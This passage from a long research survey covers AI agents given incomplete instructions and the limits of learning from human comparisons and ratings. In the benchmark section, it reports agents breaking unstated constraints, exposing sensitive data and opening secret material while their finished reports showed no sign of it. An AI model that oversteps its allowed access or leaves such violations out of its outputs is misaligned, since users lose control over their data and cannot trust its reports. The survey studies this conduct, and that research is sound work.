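Agents that weren't given the goal left the task incomplete but broke no constraints in 80 percent of runs. Agents that weren't given the constraints finished slightly more often than those with full information, but compliance fell from 98.7 percent to 4.7 percent. Every agent that finished had broken at least one constraint, and none of the 2,880 runs succeeded with any model or harness.

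Huang and colleagues looked more closely at one pairing, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness. It exposed sensitive data in 0.7 percent of runs when it had full information and in 95 percent when the constraints were missing. It failed to take the final action, such as submitting the result, in 72 percent of runs when the goal was missing and in 3 percent when the constraints were missing.

The finished work may contain no trace of a violation. In the access-log task, DeepSeek V4 Pro's twelve runs with complete or ambiguous constraints, across two harnesses, all produced the same report, byte for byte. In some of those runs, the model had opened secret material. Someone who rated only the reports would have had to give them all the same score.

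### What the zero measures

The scoring counts constraints that nobody had told the agents about, so a success rate of zero is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it seems. The version of the meeting task without the prohibition even contains the line "Before finalization, use any readiness or validation material that appears useful." An agent that opened the validation packet was doing what the request suggested.

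One user who wrote this request might be happy for the agent to open the packet, while another might be horrified. Alpay and Alpay's proof implies that no agent can reliably serve both. The benchmark scores agents only against the second user's goal, so an agent that refused to open anything unnecessary would do well on it but might annoy the first user. The zero therefore mainly measures how much agents had relied on the missing sentences.

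Judgment may still have played a part. The agents didn't need the packet to arrange a meeting, and a careful employee might leave such material alone without being told. A cleaner test of judgment uses unstated requirements that an agent can discover. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter built 205 scenarios of this type on a simulated iPhone. In one, a user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague by sharing the colleague's AirPods, one earbud each. In stereo, each listener may miss part of the sound, so the agent needs to switch to mono and center the balance, using settings it can find by looking through the phone.

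The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2 Pro, met every requirement in 48.3 percent of scenarios. In runs that met only some requirements, the agent had often acted without first checking things like the calendar or the current settings. The exact percentage means little today, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and another had passed. But missing information can't explain these failures, because the agents could have found it.

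### Whether asking closes the gap

An agent that isn't sure what a user wants can ask. The agents that Huang and colleagues tested sometimes did, but nobody replied, so the researchers estimated what replies would have achieved. For each run with a question, they replaced the actual outcome with the average success rate of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. All other runs kept their outcomes. If C is 1 for a run with a question and 0 otherwise, J is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, and F is the matching success rate with full information, then

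estimated success = average of (1 − C) × J + C × F

With the goal missing, agents asked in 31.8 percent of runs, and success rises from 12.5 to an estimated 36.6 percent. With the constraints missing, they asked in only 4.9 percent of runs. The matching success rate for those runs was 64.8 percent, and success was zero in all the others, so the estimated overall success rate is 3.2 percent (0.049 × 0.648).

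This estimate is generous about the benefit of asking, because it assumes that the user's reply supplies everything missing and ignores any constraint the agent broke before asking. But it uses the rate at which agents actually asked. If every agent had asked, the same formula would give 76.5 percent, the success rate with full information. The low figure therefore reflects how seldom agents asked, which depends partly on the harness. Across the six conditions with gaps, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6 percent of runs, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three. With constraints missing, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 26 percent of its NullClaw runs, but each GPT-5.6 model asked in fewer than 1 percent.

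Pu and colleagues let agents question a language model that played the user and knew what the researchers had removed from the task. On variants of MCP-Atlas benchmark tasks that lacked a constraint, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37 percent in at least one of three attempts when it could not ask questions and 78 percent when it could. It solved 100 percent of the original tasks. The missing constraints were mostly parameters, so the result suggests that asking works well when an agent can tell that it needs, say, a threshold or a date.

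Agents often can't tell that a request is missing details, or they notice but don't ask about them. Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions, for example by replacing the drug class "NSAIDs" with "pain relievers", and gave the questions to three deep research agents. Most often the agents showed no sign of noticing a gap. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued without asking the user. Their answers met the original need less well, especially when the scope or a technical term was missing, but their citations were about as accurate as before, so a reader could get a well-sourced answer to the wrong question. A smaller share of the agents' search terms came from the user's words, and a larger share came from neither the user nor any document the agents had retrieved, which suggests that the models were filling the gaps from prior knowledge.

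Stating an assumption did not prevent the loss of quality. In three of the four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that had noticed no gap in the instructions. This doesn't show that stating assumptions did harm, since agents may notice only the larger gaps.

Questions can also fail when the user's beliefs about the system are wrong. Sikes and Sreedharan tested this with puzzles from planning competitions, such as stacking blocks. The model saw only some of the user's goals, along with the plan the user expected, which rested on false beliefs about the starting position. It had to name all the goals. None of the models asked questions when told only to name the goals. The researchers then told them to ask questions, which another language model answered as the user. In the block puzzles, Gemma 4 went from 13 to 42 percent correct with one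 prompt and from 11 to 47 percent with another. In puzzles about planetary rovers, Qwen 3.5 fell from 52 to 37 percent.

Both results are partly due to how the simulated user answered. It often just listed the goals, which left little to infer. At other times it was wrong, once claiming that the visible list of goals was complete. After the exchange, 36 percent of Qwen's answers also included goals that the user didn't have, up from 11 percent. A real user's answer can also fail to reveal a misunderstanding. The bank customer would have said yes to "Shall I pay the rent?", because the misunderstanding was about when to pay and from which account. It would be better to ask how the customer expects the payment to happen.

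### Why a missing constraint prompts fewer questions

Agents stop to ask when they get stuck. An agent given a file but no goal has nothing to produce, and in one such run GLM-5.3 replied that there was no concrete goal and asked for one. When a request leaves out its constraints, nothing appears to be missing. The agent is told what to produce and often how, and every tool it tries will work, so it doesn't get stuck.

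The data on ambiguity fit this explanation. An agent given an ambiguous goal can pick one reading and start work, and agents asked questions less than half as often when the goal was ambiguous as when it was missing. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could hurt agents' performance more than deleting the detail, because agents often made a confident but wrong guess about what the phrase meant.

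Pu and colleagues also had to deal with deletions that leave a valid but different task. If "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" loses its age limit, it becomes "Find me all users", which an agent can carry out without noticing that anything is missing. They removed variants in which agents consistently did such a new task, because they wanted to study tasks that agents can't solve without the missing information. Deleting a prohibition nearly always leaves a valid task. Their encouraging results on asking therefore come from tasks that largely exclude this problem.

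An agent also has to think of a missing detail before it can ask about it. If the goal is missing, the question is obvious, but a missing constraint could concern any file, tool or recipient. It therefore helps to know which details people usually forget. Richter and colleagues took models that could question the user and added task-specific guidelines about what a good request contains to their standing instructions. On programming tasks with incomplete descriptions, the share of correct programs rose by about 33 percentage points. Those guidelines came from solved examples, so they cover the gaps that examples can reveal.

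A common safeguard is to have agents ask before any step that is expensive or hard to undo. This would catch the unauthorized hotel booking, which spends money, but it would do little in the meeting task, where the violation is reading a document that sounds routine from its description.

### The cost of asking too often

An agent that doesn't know what to ask could ask about everything. But Pu and colleagues note that questions interrupt the user, delay the work and, if there are too many, reduce trust. They measured the trade-off by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about the user's availability. When told that the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions in 300 runs, and the answers raised the average share of each task that it got right by 16.7 percentage points. When told that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The 142 additional questions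 therefore added 8.9 points, about half as much per question, on average, as the 124 did.

Models also differ in how much they gain from each question. On the MCP-Atlas tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved 32 percentage points more when they could ask a user questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 97 percent of runs, while Sonnet asked in 73 percent and asked fewer questions each time. Huang and colleagues found that the harness that asked the most questions about incomplete tasks also asked the most when nothing was missing.

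No fixed rule for when an agent should ask the user a question works well. If answering takes a minute and repairing a mistake takes a hundred, a question that would prevent the mistake is worth asking whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 percent. An agent that takes two hundred steps, each with a 2 percent chance of breaking some unstated rule, should then ask before every step. The user would spend more than three hours answering and might as well do the job alone. The agent needs to know which few steps account for most of the risk, or to ask one question that covers many steps, such as whether it may read anything outside a given folder.

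Stating a limit in advance takes the user less effort than answering a stream of questions. In tests by Huang and colleagues, even a vague prohibition helped. The success rate was 33.7 percent when the constraints were ambiguous and zero when they were missing, and the questions that agents asked would have raised the latter to only an estimated 3.2 percent. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the tool descriptions also differed and the version without constraints could include an invitation to look around. Huang and colleagues advise users with little time to state what an agent may do and which data it may open before anything else, even the goal. This helps only with limits that users know they need to state. The bank customer, for example, saw no reason to mention the credit card.

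## Rankings: order without strength of preference

People who can't put a requirement into words can often still recognize the better of two answers, which is all a comparison requires. But a comparison records only which answer they preferred, not how much the difference mattered. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with two models that differ on three prompts. On one prompt, model A avoids a critical medical error that model B makes, an improvement worth 100 points. On each of the other two, B's spelling or style is slightly better, which is worth 0.2 points. B wins two of the three comparisons, even though A is better by 99.6 points in total.

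Comparisons and longer rankings are ordinal data, which show which answer is better. Cardinal data also show by how much, though they don't need a natural unit or zero. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions favor the same models in every case if and only if one can be obtained from the other by multiplying all rewards by the same positive number and then adding a constant, which may differ from prompt to prompt. Multiplying every reward in the example by seven therefore doesn't change which model is better. Dividing only the rewards on the medical prompt by a thousand shrinks A's advantage there from 100 to 0.1 and makes B the better model, even though every comparison stays the same.

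Whitfill and Slocum's main theorem is that no training method that uses only comparisons can pick the best available model for every possible preference, however many comparisons it has. The proof uses two models and two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to prompt 1, and the second gives the better answer to prompt 2. One developer cares more about prompt 1, and another cares more about prompt 2. They agree about which answer is better on each prompt, so they supply identical comparisons, and the method returns the same model to both, which is the wrong model for one of them. Each dataset expresses a single developer's preference, so the problem would remain even if annotators never disagreed.

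The theorem matters only when improving the answer to one prompt worsens the answer to another, since a model that gave the best answer to every prompt would suit both developers. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs by tracking the loss on 100 held-out comparisons during a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method that needs no separate reward model. The average loss fell, but on 27 percent of the prompts it ended higher than it began, which means the model had shifted toward the answer the annotator rejected. Some of those shifts may be ordinary errors on unfamiliar prompts rather than the result of gains elsewhere.

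Strength of preference also matters within a single prompt when the outcome is uncertain. *ResponseRank* describes a choice between a risky action that usually turns out well and a safe one with mediocre results. The woman flying to Vienna might have to choose between a short trip with a tight connection, which gets her to the wedding nine times out of ten, and a slow trip that always gets her there. If the short trip is worth 1 when it works and missing the wedding is worth 0, she should risk the connection if the slow trip is worth 0.8 but not if it is worth 0.95. She ranks the three outcomes in the same order in both cases.

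### Why choice frequency is a poor measure of strength

RLHF gets numbers from rankings by using the Bradley–Terry model, which converts how often annotators choose one answer over another into a gap between the answers' rewards. Whitfill and Slocum object that this frequency can be a very poor measure of how much the difference matters. Suppose two answers differ only in an obvious spelling mistake, while in another pair, one answer gives dangerous medical advice and the other doesn't. Annotators may pick the better answer 99 percent of the time in both pairs. The model then gives both pairs the same reward gap, log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6.

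The frequency here measures how easily people can tell which answer is better. If the medical error were subtle, such as a slightly wrong dose, annotators might pick the correct answer only 60 percent of the time. The gap would then be 0.4, less than a tenth of the gap for the spelling mistake.

Frequencies also stop being informative when preferences are strong. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator facing a gap of 20 picks the worse answer about twice in a billion comparisons. People could not collect enough comparisons to distinguish a gap of 20 from the gap of 100 in the opening example.

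Most datasets contain each pair of answers only once, so they seldom show how often people prefer one answer to the other. With a single choice, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' rewards grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. According to *ResponseRank*, learned gaps stay finite largely because a neural network gives similar answers similar rewards, which lets comparisons of similar answers stand in for repeated comparisons of the same pair. In the paper's tests on synthetic data, where the true rewards were known, ordinary Bradley–Terry training recovered some information about strength of preference, but that information is indirect and can be weak or noisy.

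The size of a gap also depends on the assumed form of the noise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry model is one of several possible models, each leading to a different training objective. Under Bradley–Terry, a preference that holds 99 percent of the time is 4.6 times as strong as one that holds 73 percent of the time. If the noise follows a normal curve, it is 3.8 times as strong.

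### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Economists have long used willingness to pay to measure how strongly people want something. Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, gave more than 25,000 such judgments on conversations from two existing datasets. They ranked the better answer first and entered the most they would happily spend to get it. For some judgments, they used a unit other than money, with a reference improvement counting as 1. The annotators reported that adding a price made each judgment take roughly 6 to 10 percent longer, although nobody timed this formally.

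The prices usually look sensible. One annotator valued an improvement at 6.34 when the worse answer to a question about data structures was a spreadsheet error message. Another improvement, in an explanation of the term "nuclear family", was worth 0.13 because both answers addressed the question and the better one was only more formal and informative.

Whitfill and Slocum use these prices as targets in training. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model, a reward gap of β log k multiplies the odds between two answers by k. The new loss compares the gap implied by the model's odds with the rescaled price w:

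(β log k − w)²

A smaller price therefore sets a smaller target for the change in the odds. Ordinary DPO has no such target and treats a spelling fix and a medical fix as the same kind of win. Whitfill and Slocum prove that a reward model fitted to the prices identifies the best available model if the data cover every prompt and pair of answers and the prices are accurate.

To check the quality of the prices, they trained one model on prices and another on plain choices, then had both predict prices that neither had seen. The squared error was 56 percent lower for the model trained on prices. Some advantage was to be expected, since only that model had been trained on the task. But the result does rule out that the prices are pure noise, and it suggests that Bradley–Terry rewards don't already contain the same information. The Bradley–Terry model assumes a logistic curve for the noise in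 a comparison, but doesn't specify how gaps vary from one pair of answers to the next. This weakens their further argument that the prices don't follow the logistic curve they take the model to imply.

The most direct test of the theorem used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for an annotator to judge each model as a whole. Across 401 cases, training on comparisons favored the model the annotator preferred 83 percent of the time, and training on prices did so 90 percent of the time. In the 48 cases where the two methods favored different models, prices led to an acceptable choice 92 percent of the time and comparisons 33 percent, with ties counting as acceptable for both. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded one that looked promising, so the results may somewhat overstate the advantage of prices.

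In a simulation, a reward model supplied the exact gap for every pair. Training on these gaps gave an average reward 50 percent higher than training on the choices alone, and did better after 2,000 steps than the choices did after 14,000. People can't supply strengths that precise. With the real prices, the same training procedure on Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, gave more modest results:

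| Measure | Trained on choices (%) | Trained on prices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with annotators | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Agreement, weighted by price | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Agreement, weighted by importance | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Agreement where the difference is substantive | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Agreement where the difference is stylistic | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8 | 5.9 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified the differences as important, substantive or stylistic. Training on prices made the model better on differences that mattered more and worse on style, as intended, but did not make it right more often overall. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with another model's, the score rose by 55 percent in relative terms but only 2.1 percentage points. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. On MMLU, the best known of them, the model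 scored 56.7 percent when trained on choices and 56.4 percent when trained on prices.

These figures also depend heavily on β. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, price-weighted agreement was 47.2 percent for choices and 75.6 percent for prices. At 0.25, it was 22.8 and 28.2 percent. Prices produced higher agreement each time, but the size of the benefit is uncertain, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for this experiment.

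### What a price leaves out

The annotators did not have to pay the prices they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and real payments were not very different, but that research concerned goods that people could receive. An annotator who prices a correction to medical advice is also not the patient, so the price reflects what the correction is worth to the annotator, who may guess badly at what it is worth to the person who asked.

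The method also assumes that every dollar is worth the same, so that a five-dollar improvement is exactly five times as good as a one-dollar one. But someone with 200 dollars to spare can't offer 1,000 dollars to remove a dangerous error, even if removing it matters a thousand times as much as a one-dollar improvement in style. The prices therefore probably understate the largest differences, which comparisons already capture worst.

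People with more money may also name higher prices for everything. Whitfill and Slocum correct for this by dividing each annotator's prices by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. This works if the annotators see a similar mix of prompts. If one saw only medical questions and another only spelling mistakes, the correction would make the two sets look equally important. Only one annotator priced each item in the training data, so Whitfill and Slocum could not find mistakes by comparing different annotators' prices for the same item. On a small separate set, annotators agreed with one another about 67 percent of the time.

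Annotators can also express strength of preference without referring to money, for example with labels such as "slightly better" and "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) proposes a reward model that learns from the data how large a gap each label stands for. Its predictions fell within one level of the annotator's label about 85 percent of the time. In *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026), a person places more cards between two levels of quality the further apart they seem. The method learns how large a gap each number of cards stands for, so it doesn't have to assume that four cards mean twice the gap of two. Scores for single answers could also show strength of preference, although numerical scales have their own problems.

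Developers can also look for signs of strength that annotators give without being asked. *ResponseRank* tested three signals on a dataset in which four people had judged each pair of answers. Using agreement among the four improved the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. The annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference added only 0.6 points, which could be chance, and the time they took to answer did not help. But agreement can't distinguish between the two cases Whitfill and Slocum raise, because all four annotators would probably choose both the corrected spelling and the safe medical advice.

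### Queries as voters

The missing strengths of preference are a problem even for a developer who wants to serve each query as well as possible, because a model can't weigh every query separately. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) treats training after pretraining as learning which of a model's existing strategies, such as answering directly or checking each step, to use for which queries. The model sorts queries into a limited number of internal categories and has to treat all queries in a category alike. Choosing a strategy for a category then resembles an election in which the queries are voters, the strategies are candidates, and each query ranks the strategies by how good an answer they give.

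Zhao and colleagues draw on earlier research showing that standard RLHF amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. With m candidates, a voter's first choice gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. The candidate with the most points wins. The connection to RLHF is easiest to see when annotators compare all pairs equally often. A strategy's points on a query equal the number of other strategies it beats there, so its total points equal its total wins. A single Bradley–Terry reward fitted to all the comparisons is also highest for the strategy with the most wins.

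Their example has three queries, three strategies and a model that can't distinguish the queries. Strategy A is best for the first two queries and useless for the third, B is the reverse, and C is always second. The table replaces their symbols with numbers and shows each answer's utility, with Borda points in brackets.

| Query | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (2) | 0 (0) | 0.9 (1) |
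| 2 | 1 (2) | 0 (0) | 0.9 (1) |
| 3 | 0 (0) | 1 (2) | 0.9 (1) |
| Total | 2 (4) | 1 (2) | 2.7 (3) |

A wins the Borda count with 4 points, although C has the highest total utility. Voting theorists call C a compromise candidate because it serves everyone well without being anyone's first choice.

A different voting rule would not solve the problem. Suppose C's utilities were 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 instead. The rankings for every query would stay the same, but C's total would be 1.3 and A would be the right choice. A method that uses only rankings gets the same input in both cases, so whichever strategy it picks is wrong in at least one of them.

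Voting theorists measure this kind of loss by distortion, the best achievable total utility divided by the total utility of the option a method picks from ordinal data. A distortion of 1 means no utility was lost. In the table, picking A gives a distortion of 2.7/2, or 1.35. Picking C when its utilities are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 gives 2/1.3, or about 1.54.

### How large the loss can be

With more strategies, the loss can be much larger. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any method of learning from rankings, some set of utilities produces a distortion at least on the order of the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even if the method gets unlimited noiseless comparisons and can request new ones during training. The theorem applies when queries far outnumber both the strategies and the model's internal categories.

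A case with 100 strategies shows where the square root comes from. The queries fall into ten equal groups, each with its own favorite strategy, and the model can't tell the groups apart. Whatever the method does, it uses at least one of the ten favorites no more than 10 percent of the time. The group with that favorite could get a utility of 1 from it and almost nothing from any other strategy, while all other queries get about 0.01 from every strategy. These utilities fit the rankings because tiny differences are enough to order the strategies.

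Always using the neglected favorite would give an average utility of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.109. The method gets at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.019. The distortion is therefore at least 5.7. With 10,000 strategies and a hundred groups, the same calculation gives about 50. Real models can distinguish many kinds of query, but Zhao and colleagues show that with enough queries, the groups can be formed so that each of a model's internal categories contains nearly the same mix of groups. The argument then applies within each category.

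A limited amount of cardinal data removes most of this loss. In the three-query example, it would be enough to learn how good C's answers are on a scale where the best answer to each query scores 1 and the worst scores 0. More generally, Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps distortion below a fixed constant, however many candidates there are, if each voter also answers a number of cardinal questions proportional to the square of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Here each voter is a query and each candidate is a strategy, so 1,000 strategies would require about 100 scores per query instead of 1,000, assuming the logarithm is to base 2 and the constant factor is 1.

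Zhao and colleagues also suggest an easier workaround: telling annotators to record a tie unless one answer is significantly better. In Whitfill and Slocum's opening example, the differences in spelling and style would become ties, and model A would win the only comparison left. Ties give rough information about strength of preference, which helps more when success is nearly all or nothing than when many degrees of quality matter.

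### The experiment on backtracking

Zhao and colleagues argue that careful reasoning is often a compromise candidate. A model that backtracks, stopping to question an earlier step, takes longer and gives an answer that reads less smoothly. This is wasted effort on an easy problem, but on a hard one it may lead to the right answer. Suppose backtracking lowers the score by 0.05 points on nine problems out of ten and raises it by a full point on the tenth. The model that backtracks would lose 90 percent of comparisons with one that doesn't, yet its average score would be 0.055 points higher.

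To test whether comparisons penalize backtracking, the researchers took 50 questions from a math dataset and 50 from LiveBench, a collection of problems that includes logic puzzles. Gemini 2.0 Flash generated ten answers to each question. The researchers then selected two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and had Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between them in place of a human annotator. They gave it either instructions close to those Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors or a brief request to pick the better answer.

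With the longer instructions, Gemini chose the answer without backtracking in 78 percent of mathematics pairs and 52 percent of LiveBench pairs, and the answer with backtracking in 22 and 41 percent. With the brief request, it chose the answer without backtracking in 94 and 70 percent. These pairs compared the shortest answer without backtracking to the longest answer with it, so length could explain much of the result. When the researchers used the shortest answer of each kind, Gemini still chose the one without backtracking in 56 to 78 percent of pairs, depending on the questions and instructions.

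Human annotators might judge differently, especially if they found the reasoning useful. The conclusion is also limited because both answers in every pair were correct, and choosing the more direct of two correct answers is reasonable. Backtracking helps on problems where it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and the experiment left those out. The experiment confirms half of the pattern in the three-query example, that backtracking loses when it isn't needed. Whether the losses would outweigh the wins in a full dataset depends on how often backtracking changes the result.

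For mathematics and programming, developers can often avoid the issue by checking final answers automatically and rewarding the correct ones. Zhao and colleagues are more concerned about tasks such as planning a trip or writing a research report, where success comes in degrees and people have to judge quality. Developers who know a strategy is valuable can tell annotators to favor it, but this doesn't help discover valuable strategies nobody has thought of.

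### Whether noise reveals strength

The main objection to these results is that real annotators are inconsistent, and how often they switch between two answers indicates how strongly they prefer one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) state in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that if one person compared the same answers many times and followed the Bradley–Terry model, the choices would reveal that person's utilities up to a constant, and the distortion would be 1, meaning no loss. Whitfill and Slocum's proof depends on choices without such noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the developer who cares more about prompt 1 would choose more consistently there, so the two developers would no longer produce the same data. However, Gölz and colleagues find that some loss returns when there are several annotators who disagree.

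Zhao and colleagues reply that it is unclear when noise tracks strength of preference at all. In the backtracking experiment, a consistent preference for tidy answers would not mean that tidiness matters a great deal. They add that even if noise and strength are related, a learner has to know the relation in advance, which is the same problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

Their third reply is a theorem about another version of the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing an answer is its share of the two utilities:

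P(A chosen over B) = u(A) / (u(A) + u(B))

If two answers to a medical question have utilities of 1 and 0.1, the annotator picks the better one 91 percent of the time. The same is true if two answers to a spelling question have utilities of 0.01 and 0.001. The choices reveal the ratio between two utilities but not their size, so a learner can't tell which question matters more. Zhao and colleagues prove that the distortion can then grow in proportion to the number of strategies, not just its square root. The bound is higher, despite the additional information in the noise, because they no longer require the utilities on each query to add up to 1.

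This version is the usual Bradley–Terry model with the reward equal to the logarithm of the utility. The unknown constant in each prompt's reward is harmless if the developer wants to add up rewards. If the developer wants to add up utilities, which are exponentials of the rewards, the constant becomes an unknown multiplier on every utility in that prompt. The two versions predict choices equally well, so the developer can't tell which quantity to add up even from perfect data on choices.

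Recent work gives some evidence about how far to trust the sizes of learned rewards. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) modifies GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO generates several answers to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. *GOPO* keeps only the order of the rewards and gives the answers evenly spaced scores from 2 down to −2. For rewards of 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0, GRPO's scores are about 0.7, 0.7 and −1.4, while the new method's are 2, 0 and −2.

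Models of three sizes learned faster with the new method, which discards the gaps between the reward model's scores, and other language models preferred its answers at most stages of training. Discarding the gaps should have done harm if they were accurate. Choi and colleagues conclude that reward models trained on comparisons are better at ordering answers than at measuring the distance between them. The models may also have learned faster partly because they took larger steps. With the eight answers per prompt used in these experiments, the evenly spaced scores increase the squared size of the random part of each update by a factor of about 1.7.

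Both algorithms also discard differences in importance between prompts. Under GRPO, two answers with rewards of 100 and 0 get scores of 1 and −1, and so do two answers with rewards of 0.2 and 0. Collecting strengths of preference therefore helps across prompts only if the training algorithm preserves them. A developer who collected perfect data on those strengths and then trained with GRPO would again give the medical error and the spelling mistake equal weight.

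### Worst cases and typical training

The theorems show that every method does badly on some goal, but not how often real goals are like that. In the example with 100 strategies, the utilities are chosen after the method has made its choice, in order to make that choice a bad one. It is also unclear how to count the strategies in a language model, so the square-root bound can't be used to predict the loss for any actual system.

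Comparisons mislead when the model that wins more often has losses large enough to outweigh its wins. If a model wins a share s of prompts against another, it is worse overall only if its average loss is more than s/(1 − s) times as large as its average win. So a model that wins two thirds of the time is better unless its average loss is more than twice as large as its average win, and a model that wins 90 percent of the time is better unless its average loss is more than nine times as large. When most differences matter about equally, as in casual conversation, counting wins will usually pick the right model. In Whitfill and Slocum's test with whole models, comparisons alone were right 83 percent of the time.

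The condition fails more easily where serious errors are rare. If a medical assistant phrases 99 answers slightly better than its rival but recommends a fatal dose in the hundredth, the condition fails as long as that one error matters more than the 99 improvements in phrasing combined. Comparisons would still favor this assistant by 99 to 1, and collecting more of them from the same mix of prompts would not change that proportion.

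## Ratings: what a score measures

Ratings can record some of the strength of preference that comparisons leave out. On a seven-point scale, an annotator can give a fatal dose a 1 and a clumsy sentence a 5. In the medical example, ratings might still not change the result. If the assistant with better phrasing scores 6 on 99 prompts where its rival scores 5, and 1 for the fatal dose on the last prompt where the rival scores 7, it gains 99 points and loses 6. It still has the higher average because the scale has no score low enough for a mistake that outweighs 99 small improvements.

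### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The type of scale determines which arithmetic makes sense for a set of scores. On an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, only the order has meaning. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing anywhere on the scale, but the zero is arbitrary. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, as converting them to 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit shows. On a ratio scale, zero means none, so a ticket for 20 euros costs twice as much as one for 10.

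A scale from 1 to 7 has no zero point that means no quality at all, so a 5 need not be five times as good as a 1. Renumbering the scale from 0 to 6 would turn those scores into 4 and 0. The steps may also be unequal. The difference between 6 and 7 might be a matter of taste, while the difference between 1 and 2 might separate a dangerous answer from a merely useless one.

Averaging ratings assumes that each step on the scale is the same size. Suppose model A scores 4 on each of two prompts, while model B scores 2 and 5. A has the higher average, 4 to B's 3.5. But if a 5 is so much better than a 4 that it should count as 9, B's average is 5.5 and B is the better model. Both numberings put every answer in the same order, and the ratings alone don't show which is right. Training a reward model to predict scores relies on the same assumption.

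### Lenient and strict annotators

Annotators also use the same scale differently. Suppose lenient annotators give answer A a 7 and answer B a 6, while strict ones give A a 4 and B a 2. Everyone prefers A. If one lenient and one strict annotator rate both answers, A wins by 5.5 to 4. But suppose different people rate each answer, with one lenient and three strict annotators for A and the reverse for B:

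A: (7 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 4.75

B: (6 + 6 + 6 + 2) / 4 = 5

B now has the higher average, although all eight annotators would choose A if they saw both.

Developers can correct for leniency by subtracting each annotator's own average from that person's scores. This works if the annotators rate a similar mix of answers. If each annotator rates only one answer, a 6 could come from a lenient annotator or a good answer, and no calculation can separate the two. Raban (2024) proves, under minimal assumptions about how people rate, that the plain average need not approach an answer's true quality even as more ratings are collected, and derives an estimator that does.

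Models differ in their use of scales too. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 models as judges and found that their scores bunched near the top. On a ten-point scale, some gave an average of 7 to 8 even to answers that had lost a comparison. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the winning answer strictly higher than the losing one only 50.1 percent of the time. Comparisons avoid differences in leniency, since a lenient annotator and a strict one who prefer the same answer will both pick it.

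### Accuracy, tone and safety in one number

A single score also combines different qualities. An annotator who rates accuracy, tone and safety separately from 1 to 7 can give 343 different combinations of scores, or up to 8.4 bits of information. One overall score on the same scale carries at most 2.8 bits. If the overall score is the average, an answer with 7 for accuracy, 7 for tone and 1 for safety gets a 5, and so does an answer with 5 for everything. A model trained on such scores can make up for poor safety with good tone.

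The instructions can also give different faults the same score. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) told annotators to give a 1 to an answer that was completely useless or could cause real damage, so an AI given only the score can't distinguish between the two.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) estimated which features of an answer go with a higher overall score. It analyzed 29,347 ratings from late 2023, in which 1,396 people scored answers from 21 models from 1 to 100. Each person saw up to four answers to the same prompt. Other things equal, an answer one standard deviation longer than its competitors scored 5.6 points higher. The same increase in lists and headings went with a score 1.9 points higher, and the same increase in refusals and disclaimers went with a score 2.1 points lower. Cautious phrases made almost no difference,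 although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100. Counting such phrases is a crude measure of safety, so this result doesn't show that people ignored safety when scoring.

Asking for separate scores solves only part of the problem, because one feature of an answer can affect several impressions. Participants also rated their chosen answer on seven qualities. They tended to rate longer answers as more factual, though the association was weak and longer answers may really contain more facts. The density of names and numbers had almost no relation to these ratings. Still, a high factuality score is evidence that the answer seemed factual to the annotator, who can't mark it down for errors they don't notice.

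### When ratings and comparisons disagree

If ratings and comparisons measured the same preferences, they would usually favor the same answer. To test this, Bansal and colleagues took 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. Thirteen crowdworkers compared the answers in each pair and could declare a tie. Thirteen others rated the same 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Four workers judged each pair and each single answer. The researchers then checked whether the higher-rated answer in each pair had also won the comparison. They repeated the test on 42,000 pairs with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, as the annotator.

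| Result for a pair | Humans (%) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (%) |
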